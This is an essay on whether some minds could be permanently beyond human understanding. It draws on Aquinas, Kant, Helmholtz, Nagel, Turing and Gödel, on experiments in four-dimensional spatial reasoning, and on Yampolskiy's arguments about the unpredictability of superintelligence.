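# Could some minds be permanently beyond human understanding?

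## What the claim says

Theologians, philosophers and computer scientists have asked whether some minds could have thoughts that no human could ever understand. They usually describe a hierarchy of minds in which there may be ranks above humans, whose members understand things that no one in a lower rank can. Medieval writers placed angels in these higher ranks, while recent writers more often have in mind extraterrestrials or a superintelligence, a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain.

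The Wait But Why blog post *Is there a ceiling on what our brains can understand?* gives a popular version of the claim. It depicts intelligence as a staircase with humans somewhere in the middle. It argues, from a comparison with chimpanzees, that even a million years of excellent teaching would not let people grasp everything that a species a few steps higher could. The post also describes the opposing view that once a species learns to compute, a patient enough teacher could explain anything to it. The author favors the staircase view but concedes that the other has intuitive appeal.

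Minds form a tier when they differ from the minds below them in what they can understand, not only in speed or memory. A tier is strict when its members have some thoughts that no mind below could understand, whatever time, teaching or tools it had. The dispute is whether there could be a strict tier above humans.

### Ranking, gap and permanence

Anyone who believes that some minds are permanently beyond human understanding believes three things: that minds can be ranked, that minds at some ranks can understand things that minds at lower ranks cannot, and that this gap is permanent. An argument for one of these claims does not establish the next.

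One mind can rank above another without understanding anything the other cannot. Suppose two people can solve exactly the same puzzles, but one takes an hour and the other takes a week. We can rank them by speed, but there is no puzzle that only one of them can solve. That would still be true if the faster person were replaced by a machine that solved the same puzzles a million times as fast.

A gap in understanding may close. A six-year-old with counters can lay out groups of one, three, five and seven, count them all, and confirm that 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. If a teacher tells her the general rule, that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n* squared, she can apply it to the first four and get four times four, or sixteen. But she has checked only a case or two and takes the rest on trust, because she does not see why the rule never fails.

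A few years later she sees why the rule works. A square of counters four wide becomes five wide if she adds a border along two sides, with four counters on one side, four on the other and one in the corner. That makes nine, the next odd number. For a square of any width *n*, the border takes 2*n* + 1 counters, and *n*² + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 1)². Each odd number is the border that the next square needs, so the pattern always holds. She can now also see things that the rule alone didn't give her, such as that 9 + 11 + 13 + 15 must be 48, because it is an eight-by-eight square with a four-by-four square cut out of the corner.

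This child's case shows that a real gap between a child and the adults around her can last for years and still be temporary. It is less clear how far her case generalises, and it is not evidence that every gap closes. She closed hers partly through lessons and partly because her brain matured, and an adult's brain will not mature further in that way.

A mind can also be beyond another's understanding without being superior to it. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues against a single line running from narrow AI through human-level intelligence to superintelligence, because AI systems are likely to combine superhuman capacities in some domains with subhuman performance in others. If each of two minds is strong where the other is weak, each might have thoughts the other could not understand.

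### Coherence, truth and evidence

Any version of the claim raises three separate questions: whether it contradicts itself, whether it is true, and whether humans could ever have evidence for it.

A claim that something exists can be coherent even if nobody can give an example. This answers a common worry about thoughts that no human can state, which is that anyone who gave an example would show that a human can state it. Similarly, if the human species one day dies out, people will have written down only finitely many whole numbers, so there is some whole number that nobody ever writes down. Anyone who wrote out a number's digits to give an example would disqualify that number. The claim about thoughts may still have deeper problems, such as whether something that no human could interpret would count as a thought at all.

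Evidence is harder to find. A person baffled by a supposed proof, or by a signal from another star, may have met a thought beyond human reach, a merely difficult one, or nonsense, and bafflement feels much the same in each case. In *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure* (2014), the philosopher Michael Vlerick asks how anyone would show that a human mind cannot conceive some true account of the world. Evidence for a tier would probably have to be indirect and come from discoveries about how minds work.

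### Kinds of access

People who call a mind "unknowable" may be denying any of several kinds of access to its thought. A chess program far stronger than any person illustrates the differences. The queen sacrifice in the table comes from *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

| Kind of access | What it takes | With the chess program |
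|---|---|---|
| Predicting results | Knowing where the mind's activity will end up, without knowing the steps | Expecting it to win |
| Verification | Establishing that a claim is correct, with or without seeing why | Playing through every reply to confirm that a queen sacrifice forces checkmate in twelve moves |
| Modelling | Representing a thing in symbols or a mechanism well enough to derive correct answers about it | Running a copy of the program to obtain its next move |
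| Grasp | Seeing why something is so, and being able to use it on new cases | Seeing what made the sacrifice work, and finding a similar one in another game |
| Intuition | Perceiving or picturing a thing directly, without working it out | Seeing at a glance that the position is won |

Predicting results requires the least of the observer. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) asks what he can mean by calling the world chess champion Garry Kasparov a better player than some lesser grandmaster, when he is too weak a player to guess either one's moves. His answer is that he expects the game to end in a winning position for Kasparov. He compares this to a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict which way the friend will turn at each junction, but he is confident they will reach the airport because he knows the friend wants to get there and trusts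 the friend's ability to do so.

Nobody can consistently hold the most sweeping version of the claim, that humans could know nothing about a superior mind, because calling a mind superior already means expecting it to succeed where others fail. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, makes the general point that an observer of a sufficiently intelligent program becomes less sure of its exact actions and more sure of their final outcome.

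Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a smarter-than-human system will do, even when its ultimate goals are known. A person who could predict the system's decisions could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the system, which is by definition smarter than any person. The proof rules out at most predicting *every* decision, since a beginner can predict a champion's move whenever the rules allow only one. Yampolskiy himself allows for statistical predictions that are better than chance. He also quotes Michael Nielsen, who took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable" and thought it ridiculous to say that people could make no useful predictions about a world dominated by AI. Failing to predict a thought is also different from failing to understand it. Chess players are often surprised by a move that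 they understand perfectly well once it is played.

Most of the difficulty is in the lower rows of the table. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, distinguish having a true theory of something from feeling that one understands it, and find each without the other. Ptolemy's astronomy, with the earth at the centre, made sense to the people who learned it but was false. Physicists use the equations of quantum mechanics to describe the behaviour of particles accurately, although we cannot imagine a particle in two places at once. Mathematicians calculate with infinity but struggle to conceive what infinite space would be like. Vlerick borrows another philosopher's example of a colour-blind man who learns which things are red from what his wife points out to him. He can sort the red objects from the rest without ever seeing the colour.

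These cases involve modelling, or at least reliable discrimination, without intuition. They may or may not also lack *grasp*, and the phrase "sense of understanding" blurs the difference between the two. A physicist who cannot picture a particle in two places may still see why an experiment comes out as it does and work out what a new one would show.

Many philosophers treat grasp as an ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of car mechanics who can make sense of unfamiliar engines and anticipate how changing one part will affect the others. It also reports Alison Hills's view of grasp as "cognitive control". Someone might accept on another person's word that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, yet have only a dim idea of how the reason supports the conclusion. A person who grasps the connection can draw further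 conclusions from it. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, also holds that having a correct explanation is not enough, and proposes that people grasp a property to the extent that they can recognise instances of it. The feeling of insight is a poor test of grasp. According to the psychologist Frank Keil, cited in the encyclopedia entry, people often think they know how a helicopter gets its lift but are badly wrong.

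A strict tier of minds is worth arguing about if humans could never grasp some of those minds' thoughts. Being unable to picture something isn't enough to put it beyond our grasp, or quantum mechanics would already be beyond the humans who devised it. Some definitions set a higher standard than grasp. Yampolskiy calls a system incomprehensible when no human could *completely* understand any *fully accurate* explanation of some of its decisions. He imagines a neural network that decides on mortgage applications from a hundred facts about the applicant. An explanation that listed all hundred with their weights would be of little use to anyone, and one that gave only the top two would be inaccurate, since the other 98 also contributed. But this problem doesn't separate higher minds from lower ones, since Yampolskiy says that another AI would face it too, and he notes that people cannot explain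 how they recognise faces. Grasp also doesn't usually require completeness. A mechanic can know why an engine stalled without accounting for every drop of fuel.

### "Human", "permanent" and "in principle"

Yampolskiy also has a counting argument. A human mind has a finite number of possible states, and among the infinitely many possible minds, some have far more. If a person had to represent each state of a larger mind by a separate state of their own, at least two of the larger mind's states would have to share a representation, just as at least two of eleven letters must share a slot when they are put into ten pigeonholes. The arithmetic is sound, but it only rules out one person fully understanding an entire mind without writing anything down. It does not identify a single thought that the person could not grasp, and even a notebook adds states to the count. Yampolskiy also suggests that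 concepts requiring an IQ above 250 are out of reach because nobody has ever tested that high. This argument, too, is limited to unaided individuals, since intelligence tests measure people one at a time, without their libraries and computers.

"Human" can mean one unaided person, a person with notes and computers, a civilisation working over centuries, or someone with an artificially augmented brain. Vlerick argues that the unaided person is the wrong measure, just as the strength of an operator's arms is the wrong measure of what a crane can lift. A ten-year-old with pencil and paper can solve problems that the same child could not solve without them. Einstein conceived of relativity with the help of mathematics and several generations of earlier physics. No human could have done so if Kant's view that the human mind can conceive of space and time only as independent and absolute had been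 true of minds in general.

The choice of who must understand, and with what help, affects the answer. Suppose a machine produces a correct proof so long that one person would need two thousand years to read it. An unaided person would die before verifying it. The same person with a proof-checking program may verify it in an afternoon but grasp none of it. A hundred readers could divide it up and finish in twenty years, and each may grasp a portion while nobody grasps the whole. Their successors might then find a shorter proof that one person can understand. An augmented reader might absorb the original directly, but enough augmentation would make the reader a member of the higher tier, and it would then be misleading to say that a *human* had understood.

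People who use the phrase "in principle" set aside some of these obstacles, but not always the same ones. If only the limit on lifespan is removed, the reader will have forgotten the first page long before she reaches the last. Notes would let her look up anything she has forgotten, but if one step depends on holding ten thousand items in mind at once, she also needs a span of attention that no person has ever had. A stronger idealisation, drawn from the theory of computation, gives a person endless time and paper, so that she can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can, though carrying out the steps of a thought may not amount to understanding it.

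"Permanent" also needs defining. Vlerick and Boudry distinguish what *will* remain unknown, perhaps for lack of time, interest or money, from what *must* remain unknown to beings like us. Only the second counts as cognitive closure, the philosopher Colin McGinn's term for a mind's inability to grasp a given property or theory with the ways it has of forming concepts. The obstacle must also lie in the knower. Nobody can observe what is beyond the edge of the visible universe or predict with certainty how an indeterministic process will turn out, but a far greater mind in our place would do no better, so neither limit is evidence that minds come in tiers. Vlerick adds that the "must" is physical, not logical, because it concerns creatures with the kind of brain that humans happen to have.

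The claim that some thoughts are out of human reach is trivially true of people as they are, since there is already more in print than anyone could read. If we lift every limit and allow any augmentation, the claim is false almost by definition. People can usefully argue about whether someone with an ordinary human brain would still be unable to understand some thoughts, even given a very long life, good teachers, colleagues, notes and computers.

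## From angels to four-dimensional space: intuition and modelling before computers

### Aquinas's ranked angels

Theologians had a detailed theory of minds above ours long before computers. In *Summa Theologiae*, the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas ranks angels by how they understand things. He held that God knows everything through one thing, his own essence, while every created mind needs several "species", the mental forms through which it knows things. Lower minds need more of them. In the article *Whether the higher angels understand by more universal species*, Aquinas compares this to a difference among people, some of whom cannot grasp a point until someone explains every detail, while others understand a great deal from very little.

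Aquinas argues that the higher angels' forms can be fewer and more general without making their knowledge vaguer. Knowledge can be general in what it tells us about a thing or in the means by which we know it. Someone who knows only that a man is an animal has the first kind, and doesn't know much about him. On Aquinas's account, the higher angels have the second kind. Newton's law of gravitation is a modern example of this second kind. A student might learn one rule for falling stones, another for the tides and another for the planets. Newton's law replaces all of these and still gives a definite answer in each case.

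Aquinas's angels also don't need to reason. In *Of The Mode Of Angelic Knowledge* he writes that humans reach the truth by moving from one known thing to another because our intellect is weak. An angel who knows a principle immediately sees everything that follows from it, so it can understand a syllogism but never learns anything from one.

Aquinas's angels also teach one another, so the gap between ranks is not complete. In *Whether one angel enlightens another* he says that a higher angel conceives a truth in a universal way that a lower angel's intellect is not powerful enough to receive. The higher angel therefore divides the truth into parts that the lower one can take in, as a human teacher does for a class. Higher angels pass on what they know, but Aquinas says lower angels receive it less perfectly, just as a pupil understands the same thing less well than his master.

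Whether this is a strict tier depends on what counts as the same thought. If two minds share a thought whenever they understand the same truth, nothing the higher angel knows is permanently closed to the lower one. If seeing the truth all at once is part of the thought, the lower angel never has that thought. The comparison with master and pupil supports the first reading, because Aquinas says that both understand the same thing.

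According to Aquinas, humans are worse placed than the lower angels because our intellect always works from sensory images and so cannot take in a universal truth directly. In *Whether an angel can enlighten man*, he says that angels teach us through likenesses of things we can sense.

Aquinas is stricter about whether we can understand what an angel *is*. In *How The Human Soul Knows What Is Above Itself*, he responds to the Arabic philosopher Avempace, who argued that we form the idea of a material thing's nature by abstracting it from matter. If anything material remains in that idea, we can abstract again, and since this cannot go on forever, we must eventually arrive at something wholly immaterial. Aquinas answers that if angels are altogether different from the natures of material things, no amount of abstraction will lead us to understand one. He holds that in this life we can say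 what angels are not and apply a few common notions to them, such as substance. Later arguments about tiers often depend on the same issue of whether humans could reach a higher mind's thoughts by taking enough steps of a kind they can already take.

Aquinas also considers Averroes's argument that nature would have made angels intelligible for no purpose if humans could not understand them. He replies that angels understand themselves and one another. His reply shows that something can be intelligible without being intelligible to us. It gives no evidence that such things exist, because his reasons for believing in angels come from scripture and theology.

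### Kant's intuitive understanding

Kant kept the contrast between reasoning step by step and seeing at once, without relying on angels. In *Critique of Judgment* §§75-77 (1790), he calls human understanding *discursive* because it works through concepts, which always leave some details of a particular thing unspecified. The concept of an oak applies to every oak, so we have to look at a particular oak to learn how many branches it has. Kant calls this second source of knowledge "intuition", meaning the direct presentation of a particular thing, which in humans always comes through the senses. An *intuitive* understanding would not need two sources. It would begin with the whole and see the parts in it.

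Kant thinks living things show the difference. We normally explain a whole by its parts and the forces between them, but in an organism the parts also seem to depend on the whole. We can understand this only by supposing that an idea of the whole came first, as a plan comes before a house, so we think of organisms as if someone had designed them. Kant regards this as a fact about human understanding, not as proof of a designer. A different understanding might find a purely mechanical basis for the same organism.

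He then makes a claim that amounts to a strict tier. He says that human reason cannot hope to understand through mechanical causes alone how even a blade of grass comes about, and that the same is true of any finite reason that resembles ours in quality, however far it surpasses ours in degree. A faster or larger mind of the same kind would therefore be no better off.

Kant claims to know very little about the higher kind. He says we can conceive of an intuitive understanding only negatively, as one that is not discursive. He thinks it is enough to show that reflecting on our own understanding leads us to the idea, and that the idea contains no contradiction, without proving that such a mind is possible.

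Kant argues that we distinguish what is possible from what is actual because we can have a concept of something that doesn't exist. The higher mind he describes has no concepts, so it would know only actual things. It could never think, as humans often do, that something that exists might not have existed. If he is right, a higher tier of mind does not have to include all the thoughts of the tiers below it.

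Kant's example of the blade of grass is a reason to be wary of claims of permanent limits. He thought it absurd to hope for another Newton who would explain it by natural laws without any intention behind them. In 1859 Darwin explained how organisms could come to look designed without a designer, and the biologist Ernst Haeckel later hailed him as the Newton that Kant had ruled out. A defender of Kant can reply that natural selection starts with organisms that already grow and reproduce, and that Kant was puzzled by how such organisms are possible at all. But biologists have since explained a good deal of growth and reproduction in mechanical terms too. Kant based his limit on how human thinking seemed to him to work, which is weak evidence about what later people can explain.

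### Curved space and the fourth dimension

In his earlier *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant had argued that space is a form the human mind gives to everything it perceives, and he took that space to be Euclid's. If so, nobody could picture a space that broke Euclid's rules. Mathematicians nevertheless began to describe such spaces. In 1829 Nikolai Lobachevsky published a geometry without Euclid's axiom that only one line through a given point is parallel to a given line.

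The physicist and physiologist Helmholtz, in *The Origin and Meaning of Geometrical Axioms* (1876), asked what this meant for human perception. He imagined two-dimensional reasoning beings who live on a surface and perceive nothing outside it. On a flat plane they would arrive at Euclid's geometry. On a sphere they would have no parallels, because any two "straightest" lines eventually cross, and the angles of their triangles would always add up to more than 180 degrees. For example, a triangle that runs from the north pole to the equator, a quarter of the way round it and back to the pole has three right angles. These beings would reason as well as we do and still adopt different axioms, because they live in a different kind of space.

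Helmholtz then asked whether humans could picture a curved space of *three* dimensions. He defined picturing something as imagining the whole series of sense impressions that we would have if it were real. He relied on a result published in 1868 by the Italian mathematician Eugenio Beltrami, who took a space in which many lines through a point never meet a given line and mapped all of it into the inside of an ordinary ball. Straight lines in the curved space become straight lines in the ball. Objects shrink on the map as they approach the ball's surface, which represents points infinitely far away. Since the map translates statements about the curved space into statements about an ordinary ball, a contradiction in the new geometry would also be a contradiction in Euclid's.

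Helmholtz used the map to calculate what a visitor to that space would see. The most distant objects would appear only a limited distance away, perhaps a hundred feet. They would swell as the visitor walked towards them, more in depth than in width. Two lines that looked parallel would spread apart as he followed them. In a space curved the other way, like a sphere, the visitor would see the back of his own head behind everything else. Helmholtz thought that these illusions would soon wear off, as similar ones do for someone with new spectacles.

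Mathematicians had modelled curved space first, and Helmholtz used their model to work out what it would look like. He concluded, against Kant, that nothing in our way of perceiving forces Euclid's axioms on us. But he thought that we cannot picture a fourth dimension "by reason of our bodily organisation", because all our senses deal with three dimensions and a fourth would be entirely new. He compared us to a person born blind, who can learn a general description of colours but cannot imagine them.

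Mathematicians could already *model* a fourth dimension. Bernhard Riemann had defined a space of *n* dimensions as one in which *n* measurements are needed to fix a point. A point on a line needs one measurement, a point on the earth's surface needs two, latitude and longitude, and height above the sea adds a third. A mathematician can use four or ten measurements and calculate in the same way.

### Schrödinger, Heisenberg and pictures of the atom

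Physicists had a similar dispute in 1926 and 1927. In 1925 Werner Heisenberg had given up on describing the path of an electron and proposed a theory of the atom that used tables of numbers connected to things experimenters could measure, such as the frequency and brightness of the light atoms give off. Early in 1926 Erwin Schrödinger proposed a different theory, in which an electron is something like a wave. He wrote that he was put off by the difficult algebra of Heisenberg's theory and its lack of *Anschaulichkeit*, a German word that means both that we can picture something and that it makes intuitive sense.

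Schrödinger also had a philosophical reason. Some physicists had begun to doubt that events inside the atom could be described in space and time at all. Schrödinger replied in 1926 that accepting this would be surrender. He thought that we cannot change the forms in which we think, and that whatever we cannot understand within them we cannot understand at all. He accepted that such things exist but didn't believe the structure of the atom was one of them. Heisenberg told his colleague Wolfgang Pauli in a letter that Schrödinger's remarks on picturability were rubbish.

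Later that year Schrödinger argued that the two theories are mathematically equivalent, so experiments could not decide between them. His own theory turned out to be harder to picture than he had hoped. The wave for one electron spreads through ordinary space, but the wave for two depends on three coordinates for each electron, so it spreads through six dimensions, and the wave for three spreads through nine.

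Heisenberg put the word *anschaulich* in the title of his 1927 paper on the uncertainty principle and gave the word a new definition. He wrote that we understand a theory intuitively when we can see in all simple cases what it implies for experiments and have checked that it does not contradict itself. This standard is close to what we have called grasp, and a physicist can meet it without picturing what the theory describes.

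Schrödinger was right that pictures help. Most physicists found his waves easier to work with than Heisenberg's tables, and students still learn the waves first. But the success of quantum mechanics counts against his claim that we cannot understand what we cannot picture in space and time.

### The ball that outgrows its box

A problem in geometry shows how much people can understand about something they can't picture. A square with sides of length 4 has a disc of radius 1 in each corner, touching the two sides that meet there. A smaller disc fits in the gap between the four discs and touches all of them. Similarly, a cube with sides of length 4 has a ball of radius 1 in each of its eight corners, and a smaller ball fits between them, touching all eight. The problem is to find the radius of the central ball in the *n*-dimensional version.

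Measure everything from the centre of the box, so that each wall is at a distance of 2. Each corner ball has its centre at a distance of 1 from the walls it touches, so every one of the centre's *n* coordinates is either 1 or −1. Pythagoras's theorem works in any number of dimensions, and it gives the distance from the middle of the box to the centre of a corner ball:

√(1² + 1² + … + 1²) = √*n*

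The corner ball takes up the last 1 of this distance, so the central ball has a radius of √*n* − 1.

In the square the radius is 0.41, and in the cube it is 0.73. In four dimensions it is exactly 1, so the central ball is as big as the balls around it. In nine dimensions it is 2, and the central ball touches the walls. In ten dimensions it is 2.16, and the ball sticks out of the box. From 1,206 dimensions onwards the central ball has a greater volume than the box.

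No picture shows this, because in every version we can draw, the corner balls keep the central one well inside the box. But we can still understand why it happens. Each new dimension moves the corners further from the middle but leaves the walls where they were. In ten dimensions the corners are 6.3 from the middle, while the walls are still only 2 away. The corner balls have moved out with the corners, which leaves room for the central ball to extend past the middle of each wall.

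Someone who follows this argument can also answer new questions. For example, she can work out that if we doubled the size of the box and all the corner balls, the central ball would still break through in ten dimensions. She therefore grasps the arrangement, although she has no intuition of it. Vlerick and Boudry call this psychological closure without cognitive closure. Other things we cannot picture may not have such a short explanation.

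### Can practice turn a model into an intuition?

Psychologists can partly test Helmholtz's claim that our bodies prevent us from picturing a fourth dimension. According to the Cognitive NeuroSystems Lab's *4D*, early experiments found that people readily learned to move around virtual environments with four spatial dimensions and could easily keep track of landmarks. But a person can keep track of landmarks without understanding how the space fits together.

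Aflalo and Graziano used a harder test in *Four-Dimensional Spatial Reasoning in Humans* (2008). Five adults played a computer game at home in which they travelled along a winding corridor and then had to point straight back to its hidden entrance. The program drew the four-dimensional corridors on a flat screen, much as an ordinary video game draws three-dimensional ones. Each corridor had four straight stretches and three right-angled bends. One bend went left or right, another up or down, and the third in one of two directions along the fourth dimension, which the researchers called "hot" and "cold". The screen showed hotter things in red and colder things in blue.

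The players could only move forwards or backwards, so they had to rotate at every bend, and a corridor that had been in front of them might then lie to the left or in the cold direction. This meant they could not treat "hot" as just a colour label. After each run the program showed them how many degrees their pointing was off. Random pointing would give an average error of 90 degrees. Aflalo and Graziano calculated that a player with perfect three-dimensional skills who ignored one of the four stretches would still be off by 28 degrees on average, so a player needed an average error below 28 degrees to show any ability in four dimensions.

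| Player | Runs in 4-D mazes | Average error, first ten runs | Average error, last ten runs | Average error in 3-D mazes, last ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 | 97° | 16° | 17° |
| 2 | 82 | 79° | 16° | 13° |
| 3 | 52 | 64° | 8° | 12° |
| 4 | 62 | 62° | 17° | 7° |
| 5 | 164 | 73° | 28° | 15° |

Four of the five players beat the 28-degree mark, and two of them eventually pointed at least as accurately in four dimensions as in three. Their progress was uneven. The first player stayed at an average error of about 46 degrees from the 20th run to the 140th, then improved sharply. The fifth stopped playing without showing any four-dimensional ability, and the data don't show whether more practice would have helped.

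These results show that people can learn to get right answers about a four-dimensional space, but not that anyone learned to *picture* one. A player could have kept a running tally of four distances and swapped them around at each bend, which would be modelling. The players were unsupervised and spent between one and four minutes on an average four-dimensional maze, so they had time to work things out. Aflalo and Graziano's interpretation, that the brain handles space with general rules and has no built-in map of three dimensions, fits both picturing and modelling.

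Another experiment from the same period came closer to testing intuition. People with a basic knowledge of geometry used virtual reality to view line segments in four-dimensional space, and judged their lengths and the angles between them. Although they had very little practice and no feedback on their answers, their judgements took account of the fourth dimension. The researchers concluded that people were using visual imagery rather than algebra, but described the imagery as primitive and short-lived.

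People looking at a four-dimensional figure may also not see it whole. According to *A Live Experience of Four-Dimensional Structure*, a viewer looking at the flat outline of a hypercube, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, can shift between as many as 28 interpretations of it. Each is a three-dimensional view of one part of the figure.

Later experiments on *curved* space have been less encouraging, although Helmholtz thought it would be the easier case. Kim (2024) tested 20 young adults in virtual reality and found that they had a strong bias towards treating a sphere as flat when they tried to keep track of their position on it. In another experiment, people travelled through curved virtual spaces and then tried to return to their starting point. They headed for where it would have been in flat space, even after exploration that should have made the curvature obvious. Helmholtz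 may have been too optimistic when he imagined a visitor getting used to curved space within hours. However, none of these experiments kept people in a curved world for weeks or repeated the four-dimensional maze test.

The evidence for a trained intuition of four dimensions is therefore weak and comes from small samples and simple tasks. Long before the experiments, mathematicians had provided much stronger evidence that people can reason correctly about four dimensions.

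### What a model may leave out

In the ball example, we missed no facts by being unable to picture the arrangement, because everything about it follows from its coordinates. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) that experience is different, and that a perfect model of a bat would still leave something out.

Many bats find their way by making high-pitched cries and listening to the echoes. A biologist can measure the cries, trace the signals through the bat's brain and predict which way it will turn. Thomas Nagel thinks there is also something it is like *for the bat* to perceive the world this way, and that we wouldn't learn what it is like from any of these findings. He adds that if he imagined having webbed arms and hanging upside down in an attic all day, he would learn only what it would be like for him to behave like a bat.

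Nagel's explanation starts with the observation that science usually progresses by depending less and less on any particular point of view. A Martian scientist without eyesight could understand a rainbow as a physical phenomenon without ever knowing how it looks to us, because a rainbow is more than the way it looks. But an experience exists only from someone's point of view, so if we leave that out, we lose the thing we were trying to understand. He infers that there may be facts humans could never comprehend, even if our species lasted forever, because we are not built to form the concepts they require.

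The philosophers Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis gave an influential reply in the 1980s, arguing that knowing what an experience is like is a set of abilities, such as imagining the experience and recognising it when it comes. A person who has never tasted coffee lacks these abilities, but on this view she could learn every fact about coffee from a book. If they are right, a complete science of bats would leave out no truths, and we would lack only an ability. Nagel's supporters find this hard to accept, because someone who tastes coffee for the first time seems to learn a new fact.

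Even on Nagel's view, the barrier may not be complete. He mentions that some blind people detect objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane and listening to the echoes. Someone who knew what that was like might be able to imagine roughly what a bat's sonar is like.

If Nagel is right, some facts are permanently beyond human understanding, but this does not put bats in a tier above us. We know a great deal that no bat could understand. Nagel also says that intelligent bats or Martians would be just as unable to know what it is like to be human, and would be wrong to conclude that it is not like anything.

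## What the theory of computation allows, from 1931

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no set of axioms and mechanical rules can settle every question about whole numbers without contradicting itself. Five years later the mathematician Alan Turing defined exactly what following mechanical rules involves. Kant had inferred the limits of human thought from how thinking seemed to him to work. After Gödel and Turing, people could prove what a given kind of reasoner can and cannot do, but they still had to argue about whether humans are reasoners of that kind.

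### Turing's universal machine

Turing started with a person calculating on squared paper. She looks at a few symbols at a time, keeps track of the stage she has reached, changes a symbol and moves on. A Turing machine does the same on an endless tape of squares, and a finite list of rules determines what it does for each state and symbol.

Two rules are enough to add one to a binary number. The machine starts at the right-hand digit. If it reads a 1, it writes a 0 and moves one square left. If it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes a 1 and stops. It turns 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve) by changing the last two digits to 0 and the one before them to 1.

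A machine's list of rules is text, so a tape can hold it. Turing used this to design one machine that emulates all the others. Its tape holds the other machine's rules, a copy of the other machine's tape, and a note of its current state and position. The universal machine looks up the rule for that state and symbol, makes the change on the copied tape, updates the note and repeats. Its own rules stay the same however complicated the other machine is, and it does not need many. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) mentions a universal machine with only 22 rules.

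A person can follow 22 rules, so with endless time and paper she can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. Universality guarantees that she will reach the same output as the computer, or go on forever if it would, but not that she will finish quickly or see why the output is right. It applies to another mind only if that mind's thinking is a computation of this kind. The novelist Greg Egan and the physicist David Deutsch both make that assumption and argue from universality that no mind is permanently beyond us.

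Even with this guarantee, a person may not have time to follow a machine's work. Suppose a machine performs 10¹⁵ steps a second and a person performs one. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so the person would need about 32 million years to follow one second of the machine's work. A million people could finish it in 32 years if the work divided perfectly, but they could not share out steps that each depend on the one before.

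In *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2021) uses this kind of calculation to argue that there are tasks no human could learn. He proposes estimating how fast people work at a task and showing that even a life of 120 years would be too short. A person taking one step a second for 120 years would complete about as many steps as the machine does in four millionths of a second. But this is a limit on one lifetime. In his 2019 paper, he compared people to the simplest kinds of automaton, which cannot handle some problems that more complex automata can, but conceded that people with infinite time would be in the same class as a superintelligence.

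Carrying out the steps may also leave the person without the other mind's way of seeing things. Yampolskiy quotes the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who imagines a device that scrambles the million fibres of an optic nerve in a fixed random order. LeCun thinks a brain would never learn to see well through it, even from infancy. Someone with a list of where each fibre went could still unscramble an image on paper, dot by dot, but she would have a model of what was in front of her without an intuition of it.

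### Oracles and an endless hierarchy

Turing also found a problem that no Turing machine can solve. The *halting problem* is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

Suppose a machine H could always tell whether a program stops on a given input. We could then build a machine D that takes the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input. If H answers "stops", D runs forever, and if H answers "runs forever", D stops. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H answers, so H is wrong about D and cannot exist. *The Connes Embedding Problem* (2021) describes this as a simple diagonal argument, which works because there is a universal machine.

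In 1939 Turing imagined giving a machine an *oracle*, an extra part that correctly answers any halting question about ordinary machines in a single step. No ordinary machine can answer all such questions, whatever its speed or memory. Turing didn't explain how an oracle might work, except to say that it could not be a machine.

The same argument applies one level up. Machines with an oracle also either stop or run forever, and none of them can determine which for all machines of their own kind. If one could, we could again build a machine that did the opposite of what it predicted. Solving that problem would require a stronger oracle, but machines with the stronger oracle would have their own halting problem, and so on without end.

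Mathematicians have described a hierarchy of machines with permanent gaps between its ranks, so a similar hierarchy of minds is at least consistent. But no known physical process supplies an oracle. Yampolskiy points to theoretical models of "hypercomputation" that go beyond Turing machines, but he doesn't claim that a superintelligence would achieve it. An oracle would also be hard to recognise, because an ordinary machine with a long enough list of answers could have given all the answers we had seen.

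The lower machines can also state the questions that they cannot settle. For example, a short program could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes and stop if it found one. Nobody knows whether it would stop, but a schoolchild can understand the question and would understand the answer "it runs forever". For any single question of this kind, some lower machine gives the right answer. One very simple program prints "stops", another prints "runs forever", and one of them is right about this search. But ordinary machines lack a *general method* that is right about every program.

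A strict tier requires more than this. It must include a particular thought that no mind below it could understand. An oracle might still provide such a thought if it gave us a true answer for which there was no reason a human could ever follow. Gödel considered whether mathematics contains such truths.

### Gödel's disjunction

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel drew a conclusion about minds from his 1931 theorem. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) quotes him as saying that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", even within pure mathematics, or there are absolutely unsolvable problems about whether equations have whole-number solutions. He added that both might be true.

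Suppose we listed every statement about whole numbers that an ideal mathematician could ever prove, and all of them were true. If no machine could print exactly this list, the mathematician surpasses every machine. If some machine could, then by Gödel's theorem the list is missing a true statement, such as the statement that the machine's rules never lead to a contradiction. The mathematician could understand this statement but never prove it.

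*The Code of Mathematics* (2018) quotes another remark by Gödel, that a mind equivalent to a finite machine could not fully understand how it works. If the mathematician could establish that certain rules were her own and led only to truths, she would have proved that they never lead to a contradiction, which she cannot do.

Gödel believed that the human mind surpasses all machines and that no problem is absolutely unsolvable. He was impressed that mathematicians keep finding new axioms. *On the depth of Gödel's incompleteness theorem* (2020) reports a consensus that either the mind surpasses all machines or some problems are absolutely unsolvable, or both, but no compelling evidence for or against either claim alone.

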